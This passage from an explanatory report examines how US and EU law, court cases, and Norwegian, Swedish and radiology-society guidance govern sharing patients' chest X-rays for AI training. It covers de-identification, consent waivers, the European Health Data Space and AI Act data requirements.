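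For chest X-rays, the rule on dates probably limits research the most. A file that keeps only the year does not show whether two X-rays of the same patient were taken a day apart or eight months apart, which matters to anyone training a model to recognise whether a disease is getting worse. The hospital also has to check the radiologist's report and remove the patient's name if someone dictated it, because HHS treats free text the same way as database fields.

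Safe Harbor lets the hospital give each record a code for re-identifying the patient, provided that the code is not derived from information about the patient and the hospital keeps the means of re-identification to itself. A random number would qualify, but a scrambled version of the medical record number would not. The same file can therefore need a committee's approval under the CIOMS guidelines but not under HIPAA.

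### Expert determination

Alternatively, an expert can assess the data. The expert must find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The expert can then allow details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as exact dates.

HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and requires no particular degree or certificate of the expert. It suggests asking whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it appears in a source that names people, and how far it sets one person apart from others. Year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code together single out about 0.04% of US residents, while full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. An expert who finds too much risk can delete details, make them less precise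 or alter them slightly.

The risk that patients will be re-identified also depends on who receives the data and what other information they can get. HHS gives the example of voter registration lists, which were free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient data might be riskier to share in North Carolina. Some experts who assess this risk put an expiry date on their findings because technology and public data change, though HIPAA does not require one.

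This flexibility makes expert determination better suited to imaging than a fixed list, but it is harder for outsiders to check. The hospital chooses the expert and must show the analysis to HHS on request, but doesn't have to show it to patients. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains with either method. The government last amended this part of HIPAA in 2013, so the text in force in July 2026 predates the large public chest X-ray collections.

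### Limited data sets and *Dinerstein v. Google*

Hospitals can also share a limited data set, which leaves out names, street addresses, medical record numbers and other direct identifiers. It may keep dates of treatment, birth and death, and the patient's city and ZIP code, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Levels of Identification of Data*. It is still legally protected health information. The hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations, and the recipient must sign a data use agreement that limits who can use the data and forbids identifying or contacting patients. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious violations that it cannot stop, it must end the sharing and report them to HHS.

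The University of Chicago used an agreement of this kind to give Google the records of all its adult patients from January 2010 to June 2016. Google used them to train models that predict readmissions and other medical events. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued the university and Google on behalf of everyone whose records the university had shared. The *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois sets out his allegations. The university described the records as de-identified, but they included dates of service and free-text medical notes. The University of California, San Francisco, which supplied records for the same study, left out both.

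Dinerstein had stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, and he used a phone with Google applications. He argued that Google could identify patients by comparing its location data with the dates and times of their treatment. He did not allege that Google had done so.

Records that include dates of service cannot meet Safe Harbor, but they can still qualify through expert determination or as a limited data set. The contract called the records a "Limited Data Set", which is consistent with the dates but not with the label "de-identified", because HIPAA does not treat a limited data set as de-identified. Dinerstein also alleged that the university had obtained either no expert determination or a wrong one. The allegation has some force, because an expert has to consider who will actually receive the data, and few recipients know as much about people's movements as Google. A limited data set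 needs no such assessment and relies instead on the recipient's promise not to identify anyone.

The university had told patients in its admission form that it might use and share their medical information for minimal-risk research approved by its ethics committee. The form also said that the research might have commercial value, for which patients would receive nothing. It disclosed more than many such forms do, but fell well short of what the Declaration of Taipei requires for a database with many future uses.

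The courts never settled whether the university had broken HIPAA. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so Dinerstein relied on state law, including claims for breach of contract and invasion of privacy. The district court dismissed the case in 2020. In July 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because he lacked standing, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023). Standing requires an actual or imminent injury that a court can remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Google's AI Health Predictions Project Beats Privacy Challenge* (2023) reports that the judges found no such injury because the university had removed identifying details. A similar patient would probably need evidence that someone had re-identified them or was about to, and usually only the recipient of the data would know.

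### Identifiable records without the patient's permission

Some projects need fully identifiable records, for instance to link X-rays to later diagnoses at another hospital. HHS states that the hospital needs each patient's written authorisation for this, or a waiver. Either an ethics committee or a privacy board, which may be smaller and have members with different expertise, can grant the waiver.

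To qualify for a HIPAA waiver, research must pose no more than minimal risk to privacy and must need both the waiver and the protected information to be practicable. According to the University of Oregon, researchers must also justify keeping identifiers, unless the law requires them to be kept, and give written assurances that they will not reuse or disclose the data beyond what HIPAA permits. Unlike CIOMS, HIPAA does not require the research to have important social value.

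Committees applying the same rule could reach different decisions depending on how they interpret "practicably". Emory University's *Waiver or Alteration of HIPAA* states, "Practicable means possible; it does not mean convenient." A committee that took this literally might waive authorisation for patients who had an X-ray nine years ago and have since moved, but not for those who still visit the hospital every month. A committee that accepted cost as a reason might waive it for everyone.

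### When the Common Rule does not apply

The Common Rule has its own test of identifiability. It protects living people when an investigator obtains or uses "identifiable private information" about them, which means the investigator can readily work out who they are or their identity is associated with the information. An archive covering ten years of X-rays will include many patients who have died, and the rule does not protect them.

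Coded scans may also fall outside the Common Rule if the hospital keeps the key. Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens* explains that the work can become research on human subjects during a project if investigators unexpectedly learn who a patient is or decide they need to know. The project would then need an ethics committee's review unless an exemption applied.

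The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" with re-identification experts at least every four years, and to assess which analytic techniques can make data identifiable. HIPAA's list of identifiers has no similar timetable. Regular review makes sense for AI, although its value depends on agencies changing their interpretation when the technology changes.

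Even identifiable data can qualify for an exemption. Section 46.104(d)(4) of the regulations covers "secondary research for which consent is not required", and a project needs to meet only one of four criteria:

- The identifiable information is "publicly available".
- The investigator records the information so that "the identity of the human subjects cannot readily be ascertained", does not contact the patients and will not re-identify them.
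- HIPAA regulates the investigator's use of the information, and the purpose is research, health care operations or public health.
- A federal agency, or someone working for it, uses information that the government collected for purposes other than research, under federal privacy laws.

A study that used only the National Institutes of Health's public chest X-rays would meet the first criterion even if some patients turned out to be identifiable. The criterion does not depend on how the data became public, so researchers could rely on it for a dataset that a hospital should never have released, such as the New Zealand X-rays, while the files stayed online.

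The second criterion covers a hospital researcher who opens named X-rays and records only the images and findings. The Common Rule then requires no consent, but HIPAA still applies when the researcher opens the named files. An advisory committee told HHS in 2004 that researchers whose work was exempt from the Common Rule still needed patients' authorisation or, more likely, a waiver.

Under the third criterion, a hospital's own researchers do not have to satisfy two sets of consent rules for the same records. The criterion probably does not help an outside company that has received identifiable scans, because HIPAA does not usually regulate what the company does with them.

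### When a committee may waive consent

If the Common Rule applies and no exemption fits, researchers need consent or a waiver. They can seek broad consent, which the rule allows for storing identifiable information and using it in later research. Researchers must tell patients what kinds of research may follow, what types of institution might do it and how long the data may be kept. They must also tell patients that they may not hear about particular studies, including some they would have refused.

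An ethics committee may waive consent altogether if it finds that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
- they could not practicably do it with non-identifiable data;
- the waiver will not harm patients' rights and welfare;
- patients will receive relevant information afterwards, where appropriate.

The requirement to consider non-identifiable data is useful for X-rays, because a model can learn to recognise a collapsed lung without patients' names or record numbers. A committee should therefore ask why the developer wants them.

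If a hospital asks a patient for broad consent and the patient refuses, no committee can later waive consent for research on that patient's identifiable data. This respects the refusal but gives hospitals a reason not to ask, because a hospital that never asks can still apply for a waiver covering all its patients, including those who would have refused. A refusal also does not protect data that the hospital later de-identifies, because the Common Rule does not cover research on existing data if investigators cannot readily identify the patients.

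### Little about fairness

Neither HIPAA nor the Common Rule requires a dataset to represent the patients a model will be used on, or requires anyone to test the model on different groups. A committee reviewing a study under the Common Rule must find that the "selection of subjects is equitable", and should pay particular attention to people vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as prisoners and children. A committee could interpret this broadly enough to ask why a dataset contains hardly any patients from a poorer part of the city, but exempt projects and those using non-identifiable data do not have to meet the criterion.

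Another provision may discourage committees from asking the question. When they weigh risks and benefits, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. The regulation's example is an effect on public policy, but a committee could easily conclude that it is also not responsible for whether a model later misses more pneumonia in women.

HIPAA can make fairness harder to check. Safe Harbor does not list sex or ethnic group among the identifiers to remove, so a hospital can normally leave them in. But it merges everyone aged 90 or over into one category and removes most information about where people live, so a developer cannot test whether a model works as well at 97 as at 91, or in one rural county as in the next. Expert determination can remove more. HHS illustrates one technique with a table of four patients, in which every patient must share the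 same details with at least one other. To achieve this, HHS deletes the sex column and reduces age to "under 30" or "over 30".

### The Weill Cornell incident

Weill Cornell Medicine, an academic medical institution in New York, announced on 5 November 2026 that unnamed individuals had entered patients' information into AI tools for research, without the patients' permission and in violation of the institution's privacy policies. Stempniak describes its notice in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*. The information came from Weill Cornell Imaging at NewYork-Presbyterian and from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital. Weill Cornell learned of the incident on 6 September and began an investigation.

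The institution emphasised that the data did not include patients' names, but the data still contained several items that Safe Harbor would have required it to remove.

| Item | In the data? | Does Safe Harbor require its removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record numbers | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Radiology accession numbers, which identify images within the hospital | Yes | Yes, as another unique identifying number |
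| Dates and times of service | Yes | Yes, except for the year |
| Names of facilities | Yes | Not by name, but they can reveal a location smaller than a state |
| Names of healthcare providers | Yes | No |
| Diagnoses, treatment plans and procedural histories | Yes | Only if they contain a listed identifier or the hospital knows that they could identify someone |
| Patients' names, addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses and Social Security numbers | No | Yes |
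| Financial details | No | Account numbers, yes |

The medical record numbers alone are enough to fail Safe Harbor. Anyone with access to the hospital's records could use one to find the patient. The dates could also identify patients, since a colleague who knew when and where someone had a scan might recognise that person's record and learn the diagnosis. HIPAA therefore treats data as potentially identifiable even without names.

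The data would not qualify as a limited data set either, because those must also leave out medical record numbers. An expert could in theory have found the risk of re-identification very small, but that finding would be hard to justify with the record numbers still in place. Otherwise, the research would have needed patients' authorisation or a waiver, even if it was exempt from the Common Rule.

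Stempniak describes a violation of Weill Cornell's own policies, which does not establish that anyone broke HIPAA. Weill Cornell reported no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed the information or that anyone had misused it. It suspended the research, asked for all the data involved to be deleted and gave staff more training on AI and patient privacy. These steps are reasonable, but asking for deletion does not guarantee that the data are gone.

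The researchers could probably have avoided most of the legal problem with fairly modest changes. If the hospital had removed record numbers and facility names, replaced accession numbers with random codes, reduced dates to years and checked the clinical text for identifiers, the data might well have met Safe Harbor. HIPAA would then have allowed the hospital to share them with an AI company without patients' permission.

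## European Union law: research exemptions, the European Health Data Space and the AI Act

A hospital in the European Union that wants to share chest X-rays with an AI company has to consider three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of data about identifiable people. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 will let researchers and companies apply to a public body for health data, starting in 2029. The AI Act sets standards for the data used to develop certain AI products, and those standards will apply to medical devices from August 2028. For now, the GDPR matters most. Unlike HIPAA, it also binds the company that receives the scans, as long as the scans still count as personal data when the company holds them.

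### A ban with exceptions

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies. Processing includes storing scans, copying them and removing patients' names from them. Hospitals use patients' data for treatment under an exception for health care. Researchers mostly rely on either the patient's explicit consent or the exception for scientific research in Article 9(2)(j).

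The GDPR's research exception applies only together with an EU or national law, which must be proportionate and include specific measures to protect people. So it does not by itself allow a hospital to use X-rays for research without patients' consent. Countries can also add their own conditions for health data, and a project that needs no consent in one member state may need it in another.

Researchers also need a legal basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. A public hospital or university can often rely on a task in the public interest. A company is more likely to rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the patients' interests. If the right safeguards are in place, neither has to show that research is compatible with the care for which the hospital took the X-rays, because Article 5 presumes that it is.

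Article 89 sets out those safeguards. Researchers may use only the data they need. They must use anonymous data if it would serve the purpose, and otherwise should consider pseudonymising the data. A large project that applies new technology to health records will usually also need a written assessment of the risks to patients. In return, researchers may store data for longer than other users, and may refuse to erase a patient's data if erasure would seriously impair the research. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a serious breach.

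The GDPR is stricter about informing patients than about asking for their consent. Researchers who obtain scans from someone else need not notify each patient if doing so would take disproportionate effort, although they must still protect patients' interests, for instance by publishing the information. The article on data collected directly from patients has no such exemption. A hospital that reuses its own X-rays should therefore tell patients beforehand, unless they already know or national law provides otherwise.

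### Consent as a legal basis and as an ethical requirement

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. If a hospital relies on consent and a patient withdraws it, the hospital must stop using that patient's X-ray and will usually have to delete it. The regulation's preamble slightly relaxes the requirement for specific consent by allowing people to agree to certain areas of research when nobody can yet describe every study.

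An ethics committee may require consent out of respect for the patient's choice, even when the law gives researchers another basis for using the data. In 2019 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said that patients must agree to take part in a clinical trial, but that the organisation running it may process their data on a basis other than consent. Ireland's 2018 regulations cover health research in general. They normally require explicit consent as a safeguard, whatever the legal basis for processing the data, but a national committee can waive this requirement.

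*Guideline for secondary use of health records within Norwegian and EU regulatory frameworks* (Pant, Røst and colleagues, 2026) describes the same split in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR through the European Economic Area. Norway's Health Research Act accepts broad consent approved by an ethics committee, while the GDPR sets a narrower standard. Consent can therefore satisfy the committee without being valid under the GDPR, in which case the researchers need another legal basis. They should also avoid telling patients that the use of their data depends entirely on consent, because a patient who later withdraws would expect the data to be deleted.

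Some of the medical literature misses this distinction. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cone-Beam Computed Tomography for Airway Analysis* (Ismail, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2024), a review of AI for dental scans, states that patients own their imaging data under the GDPR. It adds that developers need specific signed consent to use the scans, and that patients must renew it for each version of the algorithm.

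The GDPR contains no such rule. It gives people rights over their data but does not make them owners, and the research exception can remove the need for consent. When researchers rely on consent, its scope depends on what patients agreed to. For example, a patient who agreed to the use of their X-rays to develop and improve software that finds lung disease has also agreed to their use for the second version of that software. If the company later wanted to use the same X-rays to estimate insurance risks, it would need a new legal basis, even if it left the algorithm unchanged.

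The error matters in practice because developers often retrain models. Pant and colleagues recommend regular retraining on fresh records to keep a model up to date with changes in patients and practice. Under their guideline, researchers should seek an amendment to their approval before using data for another purpose or a new analysis. This is a much better test than whether the version number has changed. A team that believed the dental review might give up a lawful project, or write to 50,000 patients after every update.

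### When data stop being personal

Under the GDPR, whether data are anonymous depends on the means that the organisation holding them, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify people. Cost, time and available technology all count, as does technology still in development, so data that are anonymous today can later become personal data. Unlike HIPAA, the GDPR has no list of identifiers.

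For years, lawyers disagreed about whether pseudonymised data were personal data for a company that had only the coded files, as well as for the hospital that kept the key. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular in 2017 and arranged its sale to Banco Santander. It invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It then replaced names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, but kept the means of linking codes to people. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them that Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. A lower court annulled that decision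 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court of Justice set aside the lower court's judgment but rejected the view that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone. If the safeguards really prevent a recipient from identifying people, including by comparing the data with other sources, the data may not be personal for that recipient, though they remain personal for the organisation that holds the key. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them. It had to tell them about Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte.

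The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Under the ruling, a hospital that replaces the names on X-rays with codes still needs a legal basis for sharing the files and must still tell patients what types of organisation receive them. The company may fall outside the GDPR if it has no realistic way to identify anyone. This would be easier to argue for a small start-up that works only inside the hospital's system than for a company that also holds location data or insurance claims on the same patients. The data can also become personal again if the company passes them to someone who has the information to identify patients.

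The ruling brings the GDPR closer to American law for the recipient, but not for the hospital. It also makes it harder for patients to check whether their data are anonymous, because that depends on what each recipient knows and can do.

### Whether the trained model is anonymous

If a company deletes its X-rays after training and keeps only the model, the model may still contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion requested by the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should assess each case individually.

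Under the board's test, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Developers have to consider all the means that they or others are reasonably likely to use. As evidence, the board suggests records of how the developer selected and reduced the training data, which methods it used to limit memorisation, and how the model performed in tests against known attacks. These attacks include attempts to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set and attempts to reconstruct the data.

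A model that outputs only the probability of a collapsed lung will probably qualify as anonymous more easily than one that generates X-rays or writes full reports, because it has fewer ways to reproduce its training data. But the developer has to show that the model is anonymous, and a regulator may treat it as personal data if the documentation is poor.

The opinion also covers models trained on data that the developer had no right to use. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, although the regulator can still punish the unlawful training. A regulator might therefore fine a company for illegally using a patient's X-ray while the product stays on sale. If the model still contains personal data, regulators have more power over it and may in some cases order its deletion. The opinion does not cover the special rules for health data, so some questions about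 medical models remain open.

### Applying for X-rays under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space Regulation came into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use mostly apply from 26 March 2029. Each country must set up a health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use health data. Hospitals and most other organisations that hold such data will have to supply it when the body approves a request. This is a large change for hospitals, which can currently decline to share their scans.

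A company that wants chest X-rays would start with the access body's public catalogue of available datasets. It would then have to show that Article 53 permits its purpose. Permitted purposes include policymaking, official statistics, teaching, better care and scientific research related to health, though only public bodies may rely on some of them. Research explicitly includes developing products and training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including AI in medical devices. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, products or devices, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company building a detector for collapsed lungs could probably meet this condition.

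Article 54 forbids anyone from using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set worse terms for insurance or loans, to discriminate in job offers, or to advertise. It also bans using the data to develop harmful products, such as tobacco and weapons, or for any activity that conflicts with national ethics rules.

The company would next apply for a data permit, describing the data, the purpose, the people who will have access and the safeguards. The access body provides anonymous data if these are sufficient, so the company would have to justify a request for pseudonymised X-rays. It would also have to show a legal basis under the GDPR. Pant and colleagues explain that where national law requires approval from an ethics committee, the access body issues a permit only after the committee has given it.

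The body normally has three months to decide on a complete application, and the hospital then has up to three more to deliver the data. Each period can be extended by three months. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more.

The company would work on the X-rays in a secure processing environment, whose operator restricts access, records what users do and checks what they take out. Users may download only non-personal data and may not try to re-identify patients. The download limit presumably applies to models too, so whether the company can take out the model it trained could depend on the European Data Protection Board's test. A model that has memorised parts of patients' X-rays should not leave the environment.

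Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and the environment's operator deletes the data within six months after the permit expires. A company that tries to re-identify patients or uses the data for a forbidden purpose risks fines as high as those under the GDPR, and the access body can exclude it from the system for up to five years.

### The opt-out and its exceptions

Nobody asks patients for consent at any stage of this process, but Article 71 lets them opt out at any time without giving a reason, and later change their minds. Countries must make opting out easy to understand and to do. This system resembles the informed opt-out in the CIOMS guidelines, but it would be acceptable under the Declaration of Taipei only because a law authorises it.

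Opting out does not affect permits that the access body had already issued, so a company with a ten-year permit could keep using the patient's X-ray. Countries may also pass laws that override the opt-out for certain public tasks or for research that serves important public interests. To use such an override, an applicant must be a public body or an organisation with a public health task, must explain why it needs the data, and must be unable to obtain them in time by other means. An ordinary company seeking X-rays for a product would not normally qualify.

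The opt-out also covers only secondary use under the regulation, so hospitals and companies can still agree on access by contract. A patient who opted out in 2029 might not realize that a company could still train a model on their scans. The GDPR would still apply to the contract and lets patients object to research on their data in many cases, but they would first have to know about the project.

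### From when images are included

The regulation sets different dates for sharing images for care and for secondary use. From 26 March 2031, health systems must be able to exchange images and their reports across borders so that a doctor in another country can treat the patient. The rules on secondary use apply to data from electronic health records from 26 March 2029, and Pant and colleagues point out that the regulation's preamble includes radiology images in these records. A hospital's ordinary X-rays should therefore be available for secondary use two years before hospitals have to exchange them for care. Images from clinical trials and research cohorts come under the secondary-use rules in 2031.

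### What the AI Act requires of training data

The GDPR barely addresses whether a dataset represents the right patients. Article 10 of the AI Act covers this directly for high-risk AI systems. Medical software is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is normal for software that helps doctors diagnose disease from X-rays.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people the system will be used on, and must reflect the place and setting of use. A developer who trained a model on data from a big-city hospital and planned to sell it to rural clinics would have to consider whether the patients and the X-ray machines differ. The article sets no minimum number for any group, so developers and assessors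 have to decide what counts as sufficiently representative. More detailed consensus lists on dataset diversity may help them.

Developers must also document where the data came from, how they labelled and cleaned the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must examine the data for gaps and for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. This fairness duty is much stronger than anything in HIPAA or the Common Rule.

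### Sensitive data in bias checks

The GDPR treats data on ethnic origin, like health data, as sensitive, yet developers need it to check whether a model works equally well for every group. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act therefore allowed developers of high-risk systems to use such data for bias checks under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) moved this permission to a new Article 4a and widened it.

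The check must be strictly necessary and impossible to do adequately with other data, including synthetic or anonymous data. The developer must protect the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, limit access to authorised people and keep the data from any other party. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

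These conditions protect patients but make bias checks harder to repeat. A company that deletes its data on ethnicity after correcting its first model will need to obtain that data again when it retrains. The ban on access by others also seems to prevent the company from sharing the data with independent researchers who want to verify the result.

Article 4a now also covers developers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI, under the same safeguards. A hospital could rely on it to test a purchased product for bias among its own patients. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU did not require these additional groups to check for bias, so some hospitals will probably never do it.

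### AI built for research

According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act does not apply to systems built and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. If a university team trains a model on X-rays and uses it only to study how lung disease progresses, the team therefore does not have to follow Article 10.

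The word "sole" excludes most commercial projects, because a company developing a diagnostic product has another purpose from the start. A separate provision exempts research and development from the act, apart from testing in real-world conditions, until a product goes on the market or into use. The company will then have to show that its training data meet Article 10, and it may be too late to find out where the X-rays came from or who labelled them. A university has the same problem if its research model turns out to be good enough to sell. Pant and colleagues sensibly recommend planning for the requirements while the project is still research.

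Neither exclusion from the AI Act affects obligations under the GDPR. Even when a model is exempt because it is only for research, researchers still need a lawful basis for processing every identifiable scan.

### What the Digital Omnibus has changed

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposals to simplify the EU's digital rules. By early December 2026, the EU had adopted the part on the AI Act but not the part on the GDPR.

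| Subject | What the Commission proposed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI | Later dates | Law: 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, a year later than planned |
| Sensitive data in bias checks | Wider permission | Law: Article 4a, since 27 July 2026 |
| Definition of personal data | A narrower definition that depends on who holds the data | Unchanged; the Council wants to keep the existing one |
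| Pseudonymised data | Power for the Commission to help decide when they stop being personal | Not adopted |
| Scientific research under the GDPR | A definition, and easier use of data for research | Not adopted |

As well as giving developers of medical devices more time, the changes to the AI Act exempt products on sale before August 2028 from Article 10, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Products intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The exemption gives a company with a weak dataset a reason to launch before August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU also told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where existing product laws give equivalent protection. The Commission may then limit how parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 10, apply to products covered by those laws. It cannot lower the overall level of protection,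 but developers of medical AI do not yet know exactly which duties they will face.

The argument over the GDPR is mainly about pseudonymised data. The Commission wanted to specify in the definition of personal data that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. This sounds close to *EDPS v SRB*, but the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board objected that it would go further, and the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. According to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, both bodies also opposed letting the Commission decide which data is no longer personal after pseudonymisation, because this would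 affect the scope of the whole law.

The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the current definition and added a provision on standards for pseudonymisation. An earlier draft had moved the idea that identifiability depends on an organisation's actual capabilities into the preamble. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised this move, since a preamble does not bind in the way an article does. The court's ruling applies regardless, so organisations that receive coded X-rays can rely on it now, although a clear article would have been easier to use.

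The proposed definition of research matters at least as much to AI companies. The GDPR's preamble already defines research broadly, including privately funded research and technological development. But according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the data protection bodies seem to believe that product development is not necessarily scientific research. Another firm, Stevens & Bolton, explains that these bodies want research to follow a systematic method and to be independent and verifiable. If they are right, a company could use X-rays to develop a product under a European Health Data Space permit, where product development counts as research, but could fall outside the GDPR's research exception if it obtained the same scans through a private contract. The Council's first draft dropped the Commission's definition, a change that the digital rights group EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the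 first draft* (2026).

The Council and the European Parliament cannot begin negotiations until the Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, attributes a pause in the Parliament's talks to divisions within its largest political group. On 19 November 2026, a year after the proposal, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). Researchers should plan around the current GDPR.

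### Norway: nine steps through the layers

Researchers have to apply all these laws at once, along with national ones. Pant and colleagues examined 16 laws and guidance documents that govern the secondary use of health records in Norway, including the Declaration of Helsinki, and combined them into nine steps:

1. Classify the project, the data and everyone's roles.
2. Find the legal basis and deal with consent and confidentiality.
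3. Obtain approval from the ethics committee and any other authority.
4. Arrange access and sign the agreements.
5. Secure the data and pseudonymise them where possible.
6. Reduce the data to what the project needs and check their quality.
7. Analyse the data or develop the AI model in a secure environment.
8. Monitor compliance.
9. Release only anonymous results, then delete or archive the data.

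The second step comes from national law, which can add requirements that the GDPR does not contain. Norwegian health workers have a legal duty of confidentiality, so even researchers with a legal basis under the GDPR need either the patients' consent or a dispensation from that duty. An authority can grant a dispensation for research if the benefit to society outweighs the risk to individuals. A hospital that wanted to share old chest X-rays might therefore need ethics approval, a legal basis, a dispensation and a contract, and none of these would replace another.

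In the seventh step, researchers keep identifiable and pseudonymised records inside controlled systems such as HUNT Cloud in Trondheim or the University of Oslo's Services for Sensitive Data. These systems already somewhat resemble the environments the European Health Data Space will require, but they may need upgrades to meet its standards. A separate plan for a national analysis platform stalled, partly because of legal uncertainty about transferring personal data outside Europe through cloud services.

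The guideline also assigns each task to someone, such as the hospital, the lead researcher or the data protection officer. This is useful when several organisations might each assume that another has checked the consent rules. Pant and colleagues worry that the workload will favour large institutions over small research groups, and they acknowledge that researchers, regulators, patients and companies have not yet validated the guideline. It appeared two months before the AI Act changed, so it still refers developers to Article 10(5) for bias checks.

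### Sweden: AIDA's imaging hub

The Norwegian guideline covers health records in general, while the data-sharing policy of the Analytical Imaging Diagnostics Arena (AIDA, 2019) deals with medical images. AIDA runs a Swedish hub where hospitals, universities and companies share these images for AI research. The January 2021 version of its policy describes what AIDA regards as common practice in Sweden. A hospital discloses images to a research institution for the activities in an approved ethics application, under the supervision of a named researcher. The institution then becomes responsible for the data under the GDPR and may use and share them only as the application describes.

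The approved application therefore serves many of the purposes that a consent form serves elsewhere. AIDA summarizes the law as allowing most research if researchers can justify it properly. It advises them to describe the risks and safeguards in detail but not to specify harmless matters, such as the exact statistical method, so narrowly that they rule out useful work later. To share the data in a way the application does not cover, they can ask the Swedish Ethical Review Authority to approve a change.

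AIDA also makes an unusual ethical argument for sharing images. Staff who extract images for research could have spent that time on patients, so researchers have a moral obligation to use the images as widely as they safely can. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because it bases the obligation mainly on the hospital's effort. The patients also contributed their scans, and some of them might have preferred fewer uses.

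AIDA publishes sample wording for ethics applications. In one sample for pseudonymised data, the institution promises to encrypt the pseudonymisation key, let only senior project leaders use it and lock the encryption key in a safe. In the samples for anonymous data, researchers state that they neither inform patients nor ask for their consent because the project does not process personal data. The reason in one of these samples is that "the first step is full anonymization".

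This reasoning is incomplete under the GDPR. Someone has to open the identifiable scans to anonymise them, which is itself processing of personal data. That processing needs a legal basis, and the hospital's duty to inform patients may apply to it, even if the later research falls outside the GDPR. AIDA warns researchers to adapt the samples to their own circumstances, and they should do so here.

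AIDA defines anonymisation as deleting the key to pseudonymised data. This is also too simple on its own, because the hospital still has the original X-rays and could match them to the copies. The policy addresses part of the problem by warning about indirect identifiers, such as time stamps and diagnoses, and suggesting that researchers make sure at least three people, and preferably five to ten, share each combination of them. After *EDPS v SRB*, a hospital could argue that the copies are anonymous for a university that has no access to its archive. That argument is weaker for images that AIDA's members publish openly, because people with access to the archive can also download them.

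## Guidance written for medical images: radiology societies and the Stanford framework

Radiologists have written guidance on using scans for AI, mostly through their professional societies. It deals with images more directly than the international declarations do, but none of it is binding, and the main documents disagree about consent, ownership and money.

Four guidance documents on medical images appeared between December 2017 and March 2020. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) published *Guidance on the use of patient images* (2017). The Canadian Association of Radiologists issued a white paper, which HealthManagement.org summarises in *AI ethical-legal issues* (2019). Seven North American and European societies published a joint statement, *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019). Five researchers at Stanford University then proposed a framework in *Ethics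 of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (Larson, Magnus and colleagues, 2020).

| Guidance | Should hospitals ask patients before sharing old scans? | Who owns or controls the scans? | Who may make money from them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCR | Not if the images are anonymous, but it recommends consent for sharing with companies | No position on ownership; radiologists must make sure that identifiers are gone | No rule on payment |
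| Canadian Association of Radiologists | Broad consent or a similar alternative | The custodian decides, as the patient's proxy | No recommendation |
| Geis and colleagues | Depends on national law; patients should know if a committee waives consent | Varies by country | Unsettled, but exclusive deals are unethical |
| Larson and colleagues | No, if safeguards are in place | Nobody owns them | Nobody, from the data; companies may profit from the tools they build |

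### The seven-society statement of 2019

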